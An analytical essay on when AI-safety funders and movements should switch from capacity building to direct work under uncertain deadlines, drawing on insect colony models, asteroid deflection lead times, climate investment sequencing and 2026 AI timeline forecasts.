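Without a deadline, the simple model implies that a movement should reinvest forever and never do any direct work, which is absurd. Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, avoids this by letting members leave and by giving both recruitment and direct work diminishing returns. A sufficiently patient movement then approaches a constant size, with constant shares of its members doing direct work and recruiting. A movement is patient enough if δ is less than *r* − γη, where δ is its yearly discount rate, including the risks of catastrophe and value drift, *r* is the return on its money, γ is the growth of labour productivity, and η measures how fast the returns to direct work diminish. If *r* is 5 per cent, γ is 2 per cent and η is 1, δ must be below 3 per cent.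 People who expect a higher yearly risk of existential catastrophe than that don't meet this condition, so the steady split is poor guidance for them. Sempere also leaves out the possibility that the movement's own work lowers the risk, which is the purpose of an AI safety group.

### The same problem in an insect colony

Biologists studied this problem in the 1970s in wasps, bumble bees and other insects whose colonies last a single season. A queen founds each colony alone, and the food her workers collect can raise either more workers, who collect more food, or males and new queens, together called reproductives. Only the new queens survive to found the next year's colonies, so workers contribute to the colony's evolutionary success only through the reproductives they help to raise. Macevicz and Oster (1976), in *Modeling social insect populations II*, found that when the season has a fixed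 length, the best schedule is to raise only workers at first, then switch abruptly to raising only reproductives.

Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, restate the model in steps of one day:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *qW*ᵢ + (1 − *u*ᵢ)*cW*ᵢ

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ*cW*ᵢ

Here *W*ᵢ is the number of workers on day *i*, counting the queen as the first, and *S*ᵢ is the number of reproductives so far. Each worker survives to the next day with probability *q* and can provide for *c* offspring a day. A share *u*ᵢ of these offspring become reproductives. The colony's success is *S* on the last day of the season. Workers correspond to capacity, reproductives to direct work, *c* to the growth rate, and worker deaths to drop-out.

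For the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg, Germany, Mitesser and colleagues estimate that *c* is 0.15, *q* is 0.95 and the season has 50 foraging days. A worker with *m* days left to work will raise an average of 3 × (1 − 0.95^*m*) reproductives. This number first exceeds 1 when *m* is 8, so the colony should make workers until the last eight days, then switch to reproductives. If workers never died, it should switch for the last seven days instead. Mitesser and colleagues calculate that the colony would produce about 40 reproductives, which is typical for colonies there, but the equations as printed give closer to 50.

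A longer season lengthens only the worker phase. Ten more days would multiply the number of reproductives by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, because the workforce grows by a tenth each day. In a very short season, a colony may do best to raise reproductives from the start, just as the group with a four-year deadline should start direct work at once. *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on colony growth, concludes that with constant returns, a colony should keep growing until about one generation before the season ends.

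Real colonies follow the rule only roughly. Avila, Fromhage and Lehmann (2019), in *Sex-allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, describe two distinct phases in many wasps, bumble bees and sweat bees. But Kramer and Schaible (2013), in *Life Span Evolution in Eusocial Workers*, acknowledge criticism that a single switch doesn't capture the biology of annual wasps. The five Würzburg colonies also raised workers and reproductives together for about eleven days. Some of this departure from the rule may be because the length of the season varies. Mitesser and colleagues think other explanations are more likely: each worker achieves less as the colony grows, the queen can lay only so many eggs, or workers sometimes pursue their own reproduction.

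These explanations have human counterparts. As a movement grows, its members may get in each other's way, and they may prefer doing research to recruiting others to do it. Avila and colleagues find that conflict between the queen and her workers favours an earlier switch to reproductives, which somewhat reduces the colony's output. The capacity model has a single planner and no such conflicts, so its answer is best read as what a well-coordinated movement could achieve.

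### What is an extra year worth?

If the deadline is more than 1/*g* years away, postponing it by a year multiplies the total work by e^*g*. When *g* is 0.25, this is a factor of about 1.28, which raises the total from 17.9 to 23.0 for a ten-year deadline and from 218 to 280 for a twenty-year deadline. For a group with less than 1/*g* years left, the same delay adds only one unit of work, but the proportional gain is larger if the deadline is very close. For example, a group with one year left can do twice as much if it gets a second year.

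The group gets the full 28 per cent gain only if it learns of the delay in time to spend the extra year building capacity. If it is already deep in the direct phase when it learns, it should continue with direct work. A fifth year at the same capacity adds 25 per cent, so late notice reduces the gain surprisingly little.

Since total work is proportional to starting capacity, the same calculation shows how much capacity the group should be willing to give up for a delay. If it gave up 22 per cent today in exchange for one certain extra year, its total work would be unchanged. A delay benefits every group working on the risk, so the relevant capacity is the whole field's. On these assumptions, a field could permanently assign up to a fifth of its people to securing a one-year delay and still do more work in total, provided they succeeded.

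An extra year adds much less to the total when growth is slow or near its limit. At 10 per cent growth a year, it adds about 10 per cent. If growth has a ceiling of ten times the starting size, an extra year adds about 10 per cent with a twenty-year deadline and 4 per cent with a forty-year one.

Delay may also bring other risks. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because early AI may make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers may fight over who leads. It gives two sets of guesses for the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century, assuming that AI does not take over and nobody seizes extreme power. The guesses are 97 and 98.5 per cent if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and 95 and 95.5 per cent if that happens in 2045, a difference of 0.11 to 0.17 percentage points of extra risk for each year of delay.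 Forethought calls many of these numbers "illegible guesses", but they allow a rough comparison. If the field's work would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point in total, and the reduction is proportional to the work, an extra year lowers it by another 0.28 points, which is more than the added risk from delay. If the whole field would achieve only 0.3 points, the extra year lowers it by less than 0.1 points, which is less than the added risk.

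## How long do early-stage interventions take to pay off?

A switching date is only as accurate as the lead-time estimates behind it, and people who work on AI risk mostly have to guess their lead times. Engineers who plan for asteroids have firmer estimates because they can calculate the value of a year's warning from the laws of motion and know roughly how long a spacecraft takes to build.

### What is a year's warning of an asteroid worth?

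The Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so a spacecraft can prevent a collision by making the asteroid arrive slightly early or late. A push along the asteroid's direction of motion makes its orbit a little larger or smaller, which changes how long each trip round the Sun takes. The difference builds up with every orbit. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) gives the relation as

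δ*M* = −(3/2) × (√μ / *a*^(5/2)) × δ*a* × Δ*t*

Here *a* is the size of the orbit (its semi-major axis), δ*a* is the change in that size, μ measures the Sun's gravity, Δ*t* is the time left, and δ*M* is the resulting shift along the orbit, as an angle. For a nearly circular orbit, the formula implies that the asteroid shifts by a distance of about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time left. A push of 1 centimetre per second, made ten years ahead, moves the asteroid by 3 × 0.01 metres per second × 315 million seconds, or about 9,500 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's radius. The same shift requires 2 centimetres per second with five years left, and a quarter of a centimetre per second with forty years left.

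The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) also uses a speed change of 1 centimetre per second ten years before impact as a benchmark, though for a rougher and more cautious shift of 15,000 kilometres. By its figures, a one-tonne spacecraft hitting a rocky asteroid 200 metres across at 20 kilometres per second would change the asteroid's speed by about that much. With only five years' warning, the same shift would therefore take two tonnes of spacecraft.

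Asteroid deflection is an exception to the usual claim, if that claim is read in absolute terms. A push today achieves ten times as much if the impact is forty years away rather than four, so this kind of direct work gains value when the deadline is later. The main reason to hesitate is that astronomers often can't tell decades ahead whether an asteroid will hit, and the National Research Council expects this doubt to cause political indecision.

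Deflecting an asteroid can be hardest to justify when it would take the smallest push. Greenstreet (2019), in *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids*, simulated 10,000 asteroids on course to hit the Earth and calculated the push that each would need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years ahead. Some needed as little as a twentieth of the push that most did, because they would first pass close to a planet whose gravity would magnify any small change in their course. The same magnification makes it hard to predict whether such asteroids will hit. For the asteroid Apophis, which now looks harmless, *Threat Mitigation* (2006) estimated that deflection would take a push of about 5 centimetres per second after its close pass by the Earth in 2029, but as little as a hundred-thousandth of that before 2020. The 2029 pass therefore mattered more to a planner than the 2036 date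 of the feared impact.

Late deflection can also take a much larger push than inverse proportion suggests. Asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across, briefly had a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Further observations ruled that out, but in May 2025 there was still a 4 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) gives the push needed to prevent a lunar impact in the worst case as 0.22 centimetres per second in November 2028, and 310 centimetres per second about fifty days before the impact. The push grows 1,400-fold while the time left shrinks only thirtyfold. The early push can be so small because the asteroid will then be at its closest to the Sun, where a push changes the orbit most, and the change will have a full four-year orbit to build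 up instead of fifty days.

A strong push may also break the asteroid into pieces that stay on a collision course. As a rule of thumb, Barbee and colleagues keep the push below a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose material would leave it. If 2024 YR4 has the median estimated mass, the worst-case deflection meets this limit only until March 2029, almost four years before the impact. They concluded in August 2025 that deflection looked impractical. Blasting the asteroid into small, widely scattered fragments was still possible, with launches as late as April 2032, several years after the deadline for deflection.

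### Which methods suit which warning times?

The National Research Council compared four kinds of response. A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that rams the asteroid, while a gravity tractor hovers beside it for years and pulls it with the spacecraft's slight gravity.

| Method | Warning time | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and shelter | Any, including days | Saves lives from asteroids up to perhaps 100 metres across, and serves as a backup for larger ones |
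| Nuclear explosion | Years to decades | The only current option above about 500 metres with less than a decade's warning |
| Kinetic impactor | Years to decades | Ten spacecraft might divert a 500-metre asteroid with ten years' warning |
| Gravity tractor | Decades | Can divert asteroids up to about 100 metres with forty years' warning |

A gravity tractor needs forty years because it takes somewhat less than a decade to build the spacecraft and reach the asteroid, a decade to pull the asteroid, and more than two decades for the asteroid to drift off its old course. Most of the lead time is spent waiting for a small change in course to grow, and extra money at the end could not replace that wait.

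In September 2022, NASA tested a kinetic impactor by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened its orbit by about half an hour and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A lone asteroid given the same change in speed would take about 37 years to drift the 9,500 kilometres in the example above. *NASA defense test kicked asteroid off course* describes a later study that used 22 observations of the asteroid passing in front of stars, recorded by volunteers, to show that DART had also measurably changed the pair's path around the Sun.

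Official exercises with invented asteroids show how delay makes deflection harder. In a NASA (2024) exercise, the impact was due in July 2038, a little over fourteen years away. Impactors launched in July 2032 would reach the asteroid five years before impact, and those launched in August 2034 would reach it two and a half years before. In the harder case, the later launch raised the number of impactors needed from 7 to 12, close to the doubling expected if that number is inversely proportional to the time left before impact. But fourteen years can also seem like plenty of time. A federal emergency official told NPR (2024) that emergency managers would have to find resources for a far-off asteroid while also dealing with tornadoes and hurricanes.

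Indecision also uses up lead time. In an exercise by SMPAG (2025), an international group of space agencies that plans asteroid deflection missions, engineers could not settle the design of most spacecraft until governments chose whether to push the asteroid's impact point north or south. A northward push would rule out kinetic impactors. Only nuclear devices could proceed without that choice, so a long enough delay could leave them as the only way to prevent the impact.

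### Why might a planner start with the expensive option?

A late asteroid mission may fail however much is spent on it. In climate policy, governments that start late can usually still act faster, but doing so costs more. In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) worked out how this extra cost changes the order in which to cut emissions.

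The traditional approach lists the options by their cost per tonne of carbon dioxide and takes the cheapest first. It treats each year's cuts as a fresh choice, as if a country could insulate most of its buildings overnight. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues instead let the planner choose how much clean equipment to build each year:

d*a*/d*t* = *x* − δ*a*

Here *a* is the emissions avoided per year, *x* is the new equipment built per year (measured by the emissions it avoids), and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. The cost of building rises faster than *x* because skilled workers and factories are scarce.

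Suppose an industry must replace 20 units of equipment within twenty years, and building *x* units in a year costs *x*² million dollars. At one unit a year, the whole job costs $20 million. If the industry waits ten years and then builds two a year, the job costs $40 million, and if it waits fifteen years and then builds four a year, it costs $80 million. At four a year, the fourth unit adds $7 million to each year's cost. Paying an extra $3 million for a second unit in an earlier year would have been better, even if another industry offered the same emissions cut for $2 million.

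Clean equipment bought today is therefore worth more than the emissions it avoids, because it also leaves less to build later in a hurry. The extra value is greatest where equipment is expensive or there is a lot of it to replace. In a simulation with seven sectors, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues found that the most a planner should initially pay per tonne of emissions avoided was twice as high in industry as in buildings. A planner could be right to spend $25 on the marginal tonne in industry while refusing to spend $15 in buildings. They gave a similar example on VoxEU, with $21 in transport and $12 in buildings.

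They also wrote there that the easier things could be left for later, which makes the result sound more extreme than it is. In the simulation, work on buildings also starts immediately, and it finishes in about twelve years. Only the share of early spending that goes to the difficult sectors changes.

Early spending also achieves little at first. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared their approach with the traditional one, giving both the same limit on total emissions and the same total discounted cost. Under the traditional approach, first-year spending was $100 billion and emissions fell by as much as 12 billion tonnes, about 40 per cent of the world's total. Under theirs, spending was $300 billion and emissions fell by less than 1 billion tonnes. The traditional plan therefore looks better on first-year results, even though nobody could carry it out.

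The dollar figures are illustrative, since they cover 2007 to 2030 and use old estimates of costs, many of which have since fallen a lot. The result also depends on faster conversion costing more. Otherwise, the best plan for each sector would be to wait and then replace everything at once. The result doesn't apply to measures such as driving less, which leave no equipment behind, and it assumes that every sector must eventually stop emitting. If a country could meet its target without fully converting industry, there would be less reason to start with industry.

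### Starting the slowest item first

The same reasoning applies to a plan whose parts have different lead times. Suppose that controlling a risk requires both a technical test, which takes one year to develop, and a body of trained inspectors, which takes eight. The deadline is ten years away, and the funder can start one now and the other in three years. The funder should start with the inspectors, even if the test would reduce more risk per dollar, because the test can wait three years and still be ready well before the deadline, while the inspectors would be ready a year too late.

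This order is wrong if the deadline is six years away, because the inspectors can't be ready by then. It is also wrong if the test is useful without inspectors and the funder can never afford both. Half-finished projects also differ in value. A city that has replaced half its buses avoids about half the old fleet's emissions, but half-trained inspectors may be no use.

Governments that might use a nuclear device against an asteroid already have the explosives, but the National Research Council thought the longest delay would come from developing a container and a fuse that work at the speed of the approach. It thought that building these and fitting them to a rocket in under a year would be very challenging. Designing and testing them before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid might cut the delay between decision and launch as much as a hundredfold, for example from a year to about four days.

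Such preparation needs people to plan it long before an emergency. In *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the agency's inspector general reported that one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor, was overseeing NASA's planetary defence office in May 2025, and concluded that staffing and budget problems were holding back long-range plans. Even a successful programme can be slow. In 2010, the National Research Council recommended a kinetic impactor test as the first priority for a space mission, and DART hit its target twelve years later.

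### How long do fields and training programmes take?

The evidence on building communities is much thinner. Ord's Forethought essay gives two lead times from his own experience. Giving What We Can took 17 years to reach its present membership of more than 10,000. Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, when Ord met him about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

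When growth compounds, most of it comes late. A field that grows by the same percentage each year, from one person to 300 in ten years, has only 17 people after five. If the deadline turned out to be five years away, the founder would have about a seventeenth of the field that ten years would have produced.

AI safety as a whole took longer to get going. Of the 70 technical organisations counted in 2025, the oldest dates from 2000, but only 13 existed before 2020. The number of these organisations has grown by 24 per cent a year since 2010, slightly faster than their staff, so new groups account for more of the growth than expanding ones. A projection made in 2022 implied 484 technical staff in 2025, but the later count was 620. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 between 2022 and 2025, though some may only have relabelled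 existing work.

Good figures for the time between training and useful work are hard to find. *Field Building Analysis*, an automatically compiled wiki page and therefore a weak source, reports that 37 per cent of the people who took a course with the training organisation BlueDot in 2022 work full-time in AI safety. That figure doesn't show how long they took to find the work, how many would have found it without the course, or how much they have achieved. The page also puts the cost of each career change at $5,000 to $40,000, but this doesn't answer those questions either. A planner who assumes a five-year lead time is guessing until somebody follows a group of students from the start of training to their first useful result.

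Ord's examples are also successes that he remembers, and people rarely write essays about movements that stalled. Suppose ten groups start in the same year, one reaches 10,000 members and the other nine stop at 100. The average is 1,090, about a ninth of the successful group's size. The AI safety headcounts may have a similar bias, since they list a closing date for only three of the 70 technical organisations, which is surprisingly few for small, young groups.

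Overestimating the current value of building capacity by a factor of nine can reverse a funder's decision. In the growth model with *g* at 0.25, building capacity is worth more than direct work if the deadline is more than four years away. Correcting for the overestimate raises that threshold to about thirteen years.

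## What does an uncertain deadline do to the value of each intervention?

A funder may know that building capacity is the better choice if the deadline is more than thirteen years away, and still be stuck, because the deadline could be three years away or thirty. What the funder can do is give each possible deadline a probability, estimate what a grant would achieve under each one, and take the average. The full set of probabilities is the deadline distribution. If *p*(*T*) is the probability that the deadline is *T*, and *V*(*T*) is the value of an intervention in that case, then

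expected value = Σ *p*(*T*) × *V*(*T*), added up over every possible *T*.

In the invented figures used earlier to compare two grants, a training programme was worth 0 if the deadline was in three years and 30 if it was in twenty. A technical project carried out today was worth 8 with the early deadline and 1 with the late one. If the two deadlines are equally likely, the programme has an expected value of 15 and the project 4.5. The project is the better choice only if the chance of the early deadline is above 29/37, or about 78 per cent. Training can therefore still be the better choice for a funder who thinks the early deadline is much more likely than the late one.

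Two other quantities make the formula easier to use. The survival probability, *S*(*t*), is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by time *t*. The hazard rate is the chance per year that it arrives, given that it hasn't yet. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast is for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

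| Presidential term | Chance that the AI arrives in this term | Survival probability at the end of the term | Chance of arrival in this term if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 49% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 35% |

The last column gives the hazard for each term as a whole. The yearly hazard is about 11 per cent for the current term, which had less than three years left in March 2026, then 15 and 10 per cent for the next two. It is therefore highest in the next term and then falls, though it is still high in the mid-2030s for anyone who gets that far.

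### How much value does a slow project keep?

Suppose that a project has a lead time of *L* years. It is worth nothing if the deadline comes sooner and *v* otherwise, however much later the deadline comes. Its expected value is therefore *v* × *S*(*L*), where *S*(*L*) is the survival probability at *L*, the chance that the deadline does not come before then.

Ord applies this to writing another book. After *The Precipice* came out, he believed too little time remained to write a second book, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same book would keep between 37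 and 50 per cent, because his median year is 2030 and the book would take effect in 2031.

The 80 per cent figure is a little too high because it assumes that the book has its whole effect in year five, but readers who change careers do their useful work afterwards. If the effect is spread evenly over the ten years after that, and the hazard rate is constant, the book keeps about 65 per cent of its value. Delays also lower its value. At the same hazard rate, a book that is equally likely to take five years or ten, and then has its effect all at once, keeps 72 per cent.

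To choose between a slow project and a quick one, the funder also needs to know how much better the slow one would be if it finished in time. Suppose a five-year project produces 3 units of value if the deadline is more than five years away and none otherwise, while direct work produces 1 unit either way. The project's expected value is 3 × *S*(5), so it beats direct work if the survival probability at five years is above one third. Its expected value is 2.4 on Ord's numbers and between 1.1 and 1.5 on Kokotajlo's March forecast. Greenblatt's even chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031 would make it 1.5, if that event is what ends the project's usefulness. The project was therefore the better choice that spring on all three forecasts, although their dates differ. If it produced only 1.5 units when finished in time, it would need a survival probability above two thirds, and it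 would be the better choice only on Ord's numbers.

More generally, a project that would be *m* times as good as the alternative is worth choosing only if its chance of finishing in time is above 1/*m*. Ord used this reasoning when he told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its value, which a tenfold or hundredfold advantage would easily outweigh. A project with a tenfold advantage does need only a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time. But multipliers that large often come from remembered successes, and correcting for the ninefold bias in the example of the ten movements would reduce a multiplier of ten to about one. Almost any chance of the project being late would then make direct work the better choice.

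Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best option about half the time after they allowed for AI. On his own probabilities, a slow option has to be only 1.25 times as good as a fast one if it takes five years, and twice as good if it takes twelve. He thinks the stronger reason against a slow project is sometimes that direct work is neglected now, rather than that the project might finish too late. He also warns Wiblin's listeners against avoiding a long project for fear of feeling like a "chump" if AI makes it obsolete. A project with a one in five chance of arriving too late will cause that feeling one time in five, even when starting it was the right decision.

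### Growth against hazard

The book has a fixed lead time, but a funder with savings, or a movement with members, can choose when to stop building and start using what it has. The rule that Tannira and Bettencourt derive covers this choice too. They write the value of acting at time τ as

*V*(τ) = *R*(τ) × *G*(τ)

where *R* is the reward for acting at τ and *G* is the discount for having to wait. If the only reason to discount is that the deadline might come first, *G* is simply the survival probability. Another year of waiting raises *R* by its growth rate and lowers *G* by the hazard rate, so the product rises while growth is faster than hazard. A fund that grows at 7 per cent a year gains about 2 per cent from a year's wait if the hazard is 5 per cent, and loses about 3 per cent if the hazard is 10 per cent. Any other reason for preferring results sooner adds to the hazard.

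When the reward rises by the same amount every year, its growth rate after τ years is 1/τ. A funder maximises the average reward by waiting until this rate falls to the hazard rate, which takes twenty years if the hazard rate is 5 per cent. The chance that the deadline has not arrived by then is only 37 per cent, so a funder who follows this rule will end up with nothing almost two times in three. This risk is one reason planners consider mixing early and late work.

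If both growth and hazard are constant, there is no best time to act. A group that grows at 25 per cent a year against a hazard of 5 per cent should keep growing for ever, although the chance that it ever uses its capacity shrinks towards zero. The growth model gives the same absurd result when there is no deadline. If growth slows over time, there is a best time to act, and the group should switch to direct work when its growth rate has fallen to the hazard rate. The table below uses the version of the model in which growth starts at a little under 25 per cent a year and slows as the group approaches ten times its original size.

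| Hazard per year | Average time to the deadline | Best time to switch | Chance that the deadline comes before the switch | Best time to switch if the average were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | After 14 years | 51% | After 10 years |
| 10% | 10 years | After 10 years | 65% | After 5 years |
| 20% | 5 years | After 3 years | 48% | After half a year |

Perhaps surprisingly, this kind of uncertainty makes the building phase longer. A group that has waited ten years has ten left if the deadline is known to be at year twenty, but it can still expect twenty more under a constant hazard of 5 per cent, so it has less reason to stop building. The plan could also turn out badly, since in every row of the table the group has about an even chance, or higher, of never doing any direct work.

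Nobody knows the hazard rate for AI, though, and uncertainty about the rate changes the calculation again. Suppose that it is equally likely to be 20 per cent a year or 2 per cent, for an average of 11. The deadline would hold off for ten years about 14 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 82 per cent of the time at the lower. A planner who reaches year ten should therefore be about 86 per cent confident in the lower rate, and the expected hazard has fallen to under 5 per cent. Tannira and Bettencourt give a general formula for hazards that follow a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like or decaying curve for positive quantities:

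hazard after τ years = *h* / (1 + *h*τ/*n*)

Here *h* is the average hazard at the start, and *n* is larger when the planner is more certain of the hazard. With *h* at 10 per cent and *n* at 1, the hazard falls to 5 per cent after ten years and 2.5 per cent after thirty.

A planner who looks only one year ahead can spend a fund too early when the hazard is falling. If the fund grows at 8 per cent a year and the hazard starts at 10 per cent, the fund's expected value falls for the first two and a half years, until the hazard drops below 8 per cent, and then rises. After a little over five years, holding the fund has caught up with spending it at the start, and after twenty years it is ahead by about 65 per cent. The point where growth equals the hazard is the right time to spend only if growth is higher than the hazard before it and lower after it. Here growth is lower at first and higher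 later, so the planner has to compare spending now with waiting much longer.

Ord's forecast has something of both patterns. He puts 10 per cent of the probability within three years, about 20 per cent within five, half by 2038 and 90 per cent within a century. That implies an average hazard of about 4 or 5 per cent a year for the first five years, nearly 7 per cent from then until 2038, and under 2 per cent for the rest of the century. A real return of 3 per cent on savings is below the hazard until 2038, while the growth rate of a field that can keep growing at 10 per cent a year is above it throughout. Kokotajlo's hazards are higher, at 10 to 15 per cent, and a community growing at 10 per cent a year, the bottom of Forethought's range for past growth, would at best break even.

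### Why a single date misleads

Planning for the median date misvalues a project with a fixed lead time, because it replaces the survival probability with 0 or 1. A five-year project begun in 2026 would finish in 2031. That is after Kokotajlo's median of 2030, so the project would be counted as worthless, although on his forecast it keeps more than a third of its value. Planning for Ord's median of 2038 would ignore the one in five chance, on his forecast, that the project finishes too late.

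A single date is a poor basis for valuing growth work, because the returns curve upwards with time. For example, the deadline might be equally likely to be 5, 10 or 30 years away, and an hour of recruiting today might grow at 15 per cent a year, compounded continuously. That hour would become about 2 hours by the earliest deadline, 4.5 by the middle one and 90 by the last. The average is 32 hours, about seven times the value at the median deadline and more than three times the 9.5 hours at the mean deadline of 15 years. The average is so high because the 30-year deadline, which has a one-in-three chance, accounts for 93 per cent of the expected value.

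This reasoning is easy to take too far, because few things grow at 15 per cent a year for thirty years. If growth stops once the hour has become ten, the three results are 2, 4.5 and 10, and the average is about 5.5. Using the mean deadline now overstates the value of recruiting. Late deadlines dominate the average only if growth continues until then, so a planner who relies on them should be able to explain why it would.

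The mean is also less useful when the distribution has a long tail. Ord's mean must be at least seventeen years, and ten of those years come from the 10% chance he gives to transformative AI arriving more than a century from now. Events in the twenty-second century have little to do with whether a five-year project will finish in time. If there is some chance that transformative AI never arrives, the mean is infinite, but the survival probability at five years is still usable.

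Ord's first argument against single dates is that well-informed people differ by decades about when transformative AI will come, so anyone with a narrow range has to be nearly certain that many equally capable people are wrong. Many of the forecasters also have wide ranges. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, and his most likely year in the March distribution was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 per cent chance that the AI would arrive by then. Ord adds that a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and will start complaining when that year passes. People can also seem to disagree when they are describing different parts of the same distribution. Ord himself thinks there is a serious chance of transformation within a few years, but that ten to twenty years is more likely.

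He doesn't accept uncertainty as an excuse for picking a convenient date. The mayor of a town beside a volcano can't ignore a 20 per cent chance of an eruption next year just because a quiet year is also credible. He also doesn't think planners can wait for the experts to agree, because by then there will probably be time only for hurried measures.

The argument from disagreement seems right, and it has a practical use because survival probabilities can be averaged directly. If a funder trusts two people equally, and one gives a five-year project a 20 per cent chance of finishing in time while the other gives it 90 per cent, the funder should use 55 per cent. Averaging their median dates would not produce anything the funder could put into the formula. But the argument shows only that the distribution should be wide. Ord and Kokotajlo both had wide distributions in March, and the book would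 have kept about twice as much of its value under one as under the other.

### What do the forecasts say, and about what?

Forecasts can be combined in this way only if they date the same event, and they often don't. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an investment firm's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence), so it is hard to see how anyone could score the prediction. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and successful forecasters, which defined the term and gave a median of 2050. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, from the first system with a particular ability to the point of no return and then everyone's death.

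The event that ends a project's usefulness also varies. Drafting an international treaty, for example, may stop being useful once governments lose the power to enforce one.

Some of the most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its August 2026 forecasts included Brendan Halstead's for an "Automated Coder". In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered AI that replaces researchers. Greenblatt gave a probability for the automation of all AI research and development in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

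| Forecaster and date (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March | AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work | Median 2030; 80 per cent interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away |
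| Greenblatt, April | Full automation of AI research and development | A little under 30 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| LEAP panel, April to May | AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Halstead, August | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code | 60 per cent by January 2030; 80 per cent by January 2035 |
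| Lifland and colleagues, November | An AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. A company could replace its programmers years before AI doubled the pace of science. But Kokotajlo and the LEAP panel forecast roughly similar abilities, and their medians were still twenty years apart.

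The November forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Now he and all his co-authors thought one was likely in 2027.

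Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of progress is more striking than it sounds, because AI may have to make researchers about ten times as fast to achieve it. Progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shortened his estimate of the time to fully automated AI research a good deal, but became only moderately more confident that automation would then set off an accelerating rise to superintelligence. A planner whose deadline is transformative AI needs to estimate both when automation will happen and how likely it is to set off that rise.

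Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Ord's median of 2038 dates from before the assessment. He repeated it to Wiblin in July but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

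Kokotajlo's median date has moved by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 at the end of 2022, though the events weren't always the same and the earliest dates are rough reconstructions. By March 2026 it was back to 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his forecast for automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A plan built around his median would have needed rebuilding every few years. But his March distribution gave about a 10 per cent chance to 2027 or earlier, so a plan based on the whole distribution would have made some allowance for the November news.

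The November forecasts change whether some slow projects are worth funding. Consider the project that has a value of 3 if the deadline is more than five years away, and let the deadline be AI that can automate all white-collar work. The project is worth funding only if the survival probability after five years is above 33 per cent. At one end of the group's range, the chance of such AI before 2028 is 65 per cent, which leaves a survival probability of 35 per cent after little more than a year. The project is then worth funding only if almost all of the remaining probability lies beyond 2031. At the other end, the survival probability at the start of 2028 is 65 per cent, and the project is still worth funding if that falls by no more than about half over the following four years. A project with a tenfold advantage could be worth funding under either forecast.

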